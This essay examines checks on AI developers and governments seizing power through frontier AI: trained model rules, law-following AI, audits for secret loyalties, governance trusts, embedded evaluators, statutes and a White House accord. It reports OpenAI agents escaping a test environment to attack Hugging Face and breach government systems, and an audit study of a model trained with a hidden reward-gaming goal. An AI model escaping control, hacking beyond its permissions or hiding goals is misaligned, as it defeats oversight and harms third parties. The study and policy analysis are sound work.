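Hospitals and insurers can refuse to use a frontier model, but they can't control what its developer does with it in its own data center. Several other checks aim to do that, including rules that developers train into their models, trustees who choose company directors, evaluators who work inside developers' offices, and laws. It matters who could remove each check alone, because a check that one person can drop lasts only as long as that person wants it to. It also matters who gains power from the check, since a government able to control every developer could misuse AI itself.

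### Rules trained into the model

Developers usually write down how they want a model to behave and use the document in training, for instance by rewarding answers that fit it. In its document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the constitution the most sophisticated document any company has published on governing its AI.

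Past plotters needed help from people who could refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse too. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining that power through a process people accept as fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still restrain it, and whether the person is acting openly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section of "red-line principles" that begins, "Human safety and human rights are paramount to OpenAI's mission." The principles rule out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding people's participation in civic life. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide in general which instructions are good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training them to do so would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

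Both approaches have drawbacks. A model that judges legitimacy might refuse to help with a plot that looks like routine work, but its developer has then decided what legitimacy means for every customer. A model that mostly follows instructions leaves more of that decision to the customer, who may be a head of government.

The developer can change either document without anyone else's agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic doesn't explain who has to approve a change. OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec in August 2026. In April it had replaced its 2018 charter with five new principles, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. In the new principles, OpenAI promises to resist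 AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", as quoted in tokenfeed's *OpenAI publishes principles for a future it is building*. The charter contained a similar promise, but OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to replace it.

The rules also don't cover every model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that it applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Armies are more likely than households to want such models.

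Training is also unreliable, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude's outputs may not always follow the text. In the worst public failure so far, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. If that's true, the attack reveals little about how well the public rules work, but it suggests that the rules may be missing from the models a company's own leaders can use. A plot by one of those leaders would start with those models.

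### AI that obeys the law

Law-following AI is built to refuse unlawful orders, including orders from its developer or a head of government. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) makes the main case for it and warns of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their employer loyally and break any law that gets in the way. Current models can read statutes, so programmers don't have to translate each one into code, as legal scholars once assumed they would. The paper proposes training agents to apply core parts of constitutional and criminal law directly, and imposing legal duties on the agents, much as the law does on corporations. Governments would use only such agents in high-stakes work.

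Making AI agents follow the law takes much of the moral judgment away from the developer, since legislatures write the law and courts interpret it. The main weakness of this approach is that rulers can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A law-following agent might have refused to help storm troopers beat people up before the vote, but it would probably have carried out many of the decrees that followed.

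Developers also can't yet guarantee that their AI will obey the law, even in easy cases. Hacking is a crime, and OpenAI's agents did it anyway. If only the developer's own policy requires lawful behavior, the developer can drop that requirement. An army that holds a model's weights could train the behavior out. A statute requiring government AI to follow the law would be harder to remove, because a leader would have to break it openly or get the legislature to repeal it.

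### How well do loyalty audits work?

A model could follow every published rule in tests and still have a secret loyalty. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. The tests with planted loyalties support this, since auditors did much better when they had the training data than when they could only question the model.

An earlier experiment also showed how much access matters. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from the software that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find that aim. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

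Anthropic later gave the same kind of task to AI auditors. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42 percent. Three independent audits, each with a 42 percent success rate, would all miss the aim about a fifth of the time, since 0.58<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.2. Real audits would probably do worse, because auditors with the same tools tend to miss the same things.

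All of these auditors had some reason to expect a hidden aim. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether the model has one, and depends on the developer for the data. A chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty in the model could hand over a dataset with no trace of it. A government could do the same with a model it had secretly retrained. Audits therefore work best when the law gives the auditor access and when any deception would require several people inside the company to take part.

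### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect most of the company's board, which can replace the chief executive. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, and the Trust first chose a director in May 2024.

Amodei can't abolish the Trust alone, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. They may have more reason to do so as the company grows. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus for selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The prospectus included a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and a warning to investors that the technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. A trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model would face shareholders with a lot of money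 at stake.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board and can remove its directors. It owned about a quarter of the business after the 2025 restructuring, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. But when OpenAI set this up, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. California's lawsuit over Hugging Face names both the Foundation and the business as defendants.

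Neither structure restrains a head of government, and boards can act only on what they know. Day-to-day limits on access might catch a plot earlier. Forethought wants security that works even against senior executives. In its simplest form, this means several people must approve any copying of the weights or change to the training. If each of three approvers had a 10 percent chance of going along with a plot, and they decided independently, all three would go along with it one time in a thousand.

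But executives hire and promote the approvers, so the decisions aren't independent. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard was explicitly not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. If AI systems replaced the approvers and answered to the same executive, that executive would in effect be the only approver.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can refuse to help, warn the board or leave for a rival. Whether they do depends partly on what happens to people who speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

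OpenAI gave few details but called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also worried that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

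They sent the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Nobody independent had ruled on the facts when the dispute became public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the firings, since a company can't protect its secrets if staff can share them freely. But whatever the reason, the firings weakened that check if they taught employees to tell evaluators less.

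California law might not have helped the three. A 2025 statute protects frontier developers' safety staff when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators among those recipients.

Employees also warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its new models well enough during tests, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Staff objections can therefore fail even when no one is fired.

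### Evaluators with a desk inside

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access much like that of employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

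OpenAI followed in November with agreements that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work at OpenAI within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If capability doubled every month, a report delayed by three months would describe models an eighth as capable as the newest ones.

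Outsiders can find things a developer misses. Görgen reports that OpenAI hadn't noticed its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Transluce's researchers discovered it.

Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but METR is at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement and can't fine the company or halt a training run. Even bank examiners can become too friendly with the people they watch. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Federal Reserve had placed at Goldman Sachs, said the Fed fired her in 2012 because she wouldn't soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied it and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but her secret recordings showed how reluctant her colleagues could be to challenge Goldman.

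### What the law requires so far

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
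| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All such models, with stricter rules above about 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | For developers, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

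A fine of $1 million is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions. The European penalties are large enough to matter, and the European Commission can also order a model off the market. It gained the power to enforce the rules for these models only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement record to judge.

None of these laws mainly concerns seizures of power. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage through one of a few means, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model that escapes control. A bloodless takeover by a chief executive whose models did exactly as ordered might not meet that definition. The EU law exempts military and national-security uses, the uses a head of government would most likely need for a coup.

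No single company or executive can repeal these laws. A president can try to weaken them, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could override those laws with a weaker federal one.

Older laws may be more useful for now. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) and the complaint show that California brought its case under its general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability, which is probably right for most of the text. But a company that makes a specific public promise and secretly breaks it may still have deceived its customers.

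### A promise made at the White House

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use.
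2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

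Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish anyone. This matters a great deal at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to check him. The external auditor is the accord's most useful part, but the company hires the auditor.

SB 53 is a weak law, but it gives a state official grounds to sue and sets a maximum fine. A signatory that abandons the accord faces only bad publicity and perhaps an angry president. The president can also forgive a company he likes, so the accord does nothing to prevent an alliance between them.

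The companies may soon write more of their own rules. Görgen says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards body for frontier AI since July, and that its tasks would include deciding how developers report incidents. He adds that OpenAI learned in August that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal and told the government on September 10 through a public mailbox.

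### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of frontier development. Officials could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

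The wait could do more against secret loyalties than the other four elements, because auditors would have two or three months to find a loyalty before the model could pass it on to its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already has a 14-day wait, which it can drop at any time.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out.

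Regulation has often protected established companies from new competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states from 1938 to 1978, and it didn't let in a single new major airline in that time. The fixed costs of following rules can also keep competitors out, even if nobody intends it. If evaluators, lawyers and reports cost a developer $30 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $300 million, and 0.03 percent for one that earns $100 billion.

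Critics also notice that Anthropic declined in July to endorse open-weight models, which compete with its products (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). In the same article, Altman worries that people frightened of AI will "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave control to a few companies.

The charge of capture fits the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan better than the speed limit. Evaluators would cost a small developer proportionally more, but the speed limit would mostly hold back the leading developer, and a company trying to protect its lead wouldn't normally ask for that. Exempting small developers, as SB 53 does, also weakens the charge, though a small company that trains efficiently might then build a dangerous model without any oversight.

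Sacks's charge leaves out another danger of licensing, which requires developers to get permission before they train or release a model. Whoever issues the licenses can make them depend on a developer's cooperation. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable offline with hours' notice and no detailed reasons. A president with permanent licensing power could do the same to every developer except an ally.

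Rules are safer in this respect if they let a company go ahead unless an official finds a specific violation. It also helps to make officials give written reasons and meet short deadlines, and to let companies appeal quickly to a court. Lawsuits after the event, like California's, give officials the least power, but they come too late to stop a coup.

### Who limits the government?

Unusually, Forethought's report gives nearly as much attention to limits on governments as to limits on companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that the military buy AI from several suppliers, that government AI never serve a party's interests, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Lawmakers would need their own technical staff to check that these limits are followed. The report also advises against merging the leading AI projects into one unless that is necessary to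 reduce other risks.

Buying from several suppliers protects an army mainly against the suppliers themselves. If each of three suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of selling it secretly loyal models, the chance that all three do is about 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one does is 14 percent, up from 5 percent with a single supplier, so the army has to arrange its forces such that no third of them can succeed alone.

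Having several suppliers can make it easier for a head of government to get around the limits one of them sets. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and still buy AI elsewhere, because other developers were willing to sell without Anthropic's two bans. A sole supplier would have been harder to replace, but it would also have had a dangerous amount of power. A law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusals would avoid this dilemma, because a president couldn't escape the refusals by changing suppliers.

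The ban on partisan use has a precedent in the Hatch Act of 1939, which restricts campaigning by federal officials. In 2019 the office that enforces it recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations. The president decides whether to discipline senior aides, and Trump kept her. A similar rule for AI would need someone other than the president to enforce it, or software that refuses partisan requests and keeps a record that lawmakers can read.

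Splitting command is harder, since the US Constitution makes the president commander in chief. The National Guard shows the promise and limits of a second commander. State governors normally command it, but in June 2025 Trump took control of California's Guard over the governor's objections. That December, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued. A law could require a judge or governor to approve any order to armed robots inside the country before they act on it. That would slow the response to a real emergency, and anyone plotting to seize power would use the delay as an argument against the law.

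Legislative oversight needs people who understand the technology. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the 1970s until 1995, when Congress defunded it. Agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate from within, but Trump fired about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, which gives Congress a stronger political reason to watch the president, at least while different parties control Congress and the presidency.

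Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It answers that no one person could remove certain others, such as government oversight and contract terms enforced by software. That may be too optimistic about contract terms, since the Pentagon pressed Anthropic hard to give its terms up. Forethought also suggests that leaders may not think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. This answer is quite strong, because a plot that needs six people to stay silent is less tempting than one that needs two.

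The hardest case is a company leader and a head of government acting together, because each would normally be the main check on the other. The company leader can change the model, and the head of government can call off the regulators. The only checks left are people and institutions that neither controls, such as judges, lawmakers from other parties, foreign regulators, rival suppliers, and employees or evaluators who are willing to speak out. The ratings below are rough judgments that assume each check works about as well as it has so far.

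| Check | Who can remove it alone? | Against a company leader | Against a head of government | Against both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published model rules | The developer | Weak | Some, until the developer gives in | Very weak |
| Law-following AI | The developer, unless a statute requires it | Fair if outsiders test it | Good against plainly illegal orders, poor against bad laws | Weak |
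| Loyalty audits | Whoever controls access to the model and data | Fair with full access | Fair if the auditor isn't the government | Weak |
| Anthropic's Trust, OpenAI's Foundation | No single executive | Fair | None | Weak |
| Several people approving access | Usually the chief executive | Fair | Little | Weak |
| Employees who can refuse | The company, by firing or automating them | Good while it needs them | Good while it needs them | Fair, and fading with automation |
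| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Fair | Little | Some, if they can publish in time |
| State and EU laws | No company or president | Fair | Little, especially in the military | Some, mostly from abroad |
| White House accord | Any company that signed it | Weak | None | None |
| Licensing controlled by the president | The president | Strong | Harmful | Harmful |
| Several military suppliers | Usually the head of government | Good | Weak without shared legal limits | Fair if the others stay independent |
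| Split command of military AI | Nobody, if it is in law and built into the software | Good | Good | Fair |
| Courts and an informed legislature | Nobody, short of open defiance | Good if they find out | Good if officials obey them | The best that remains |
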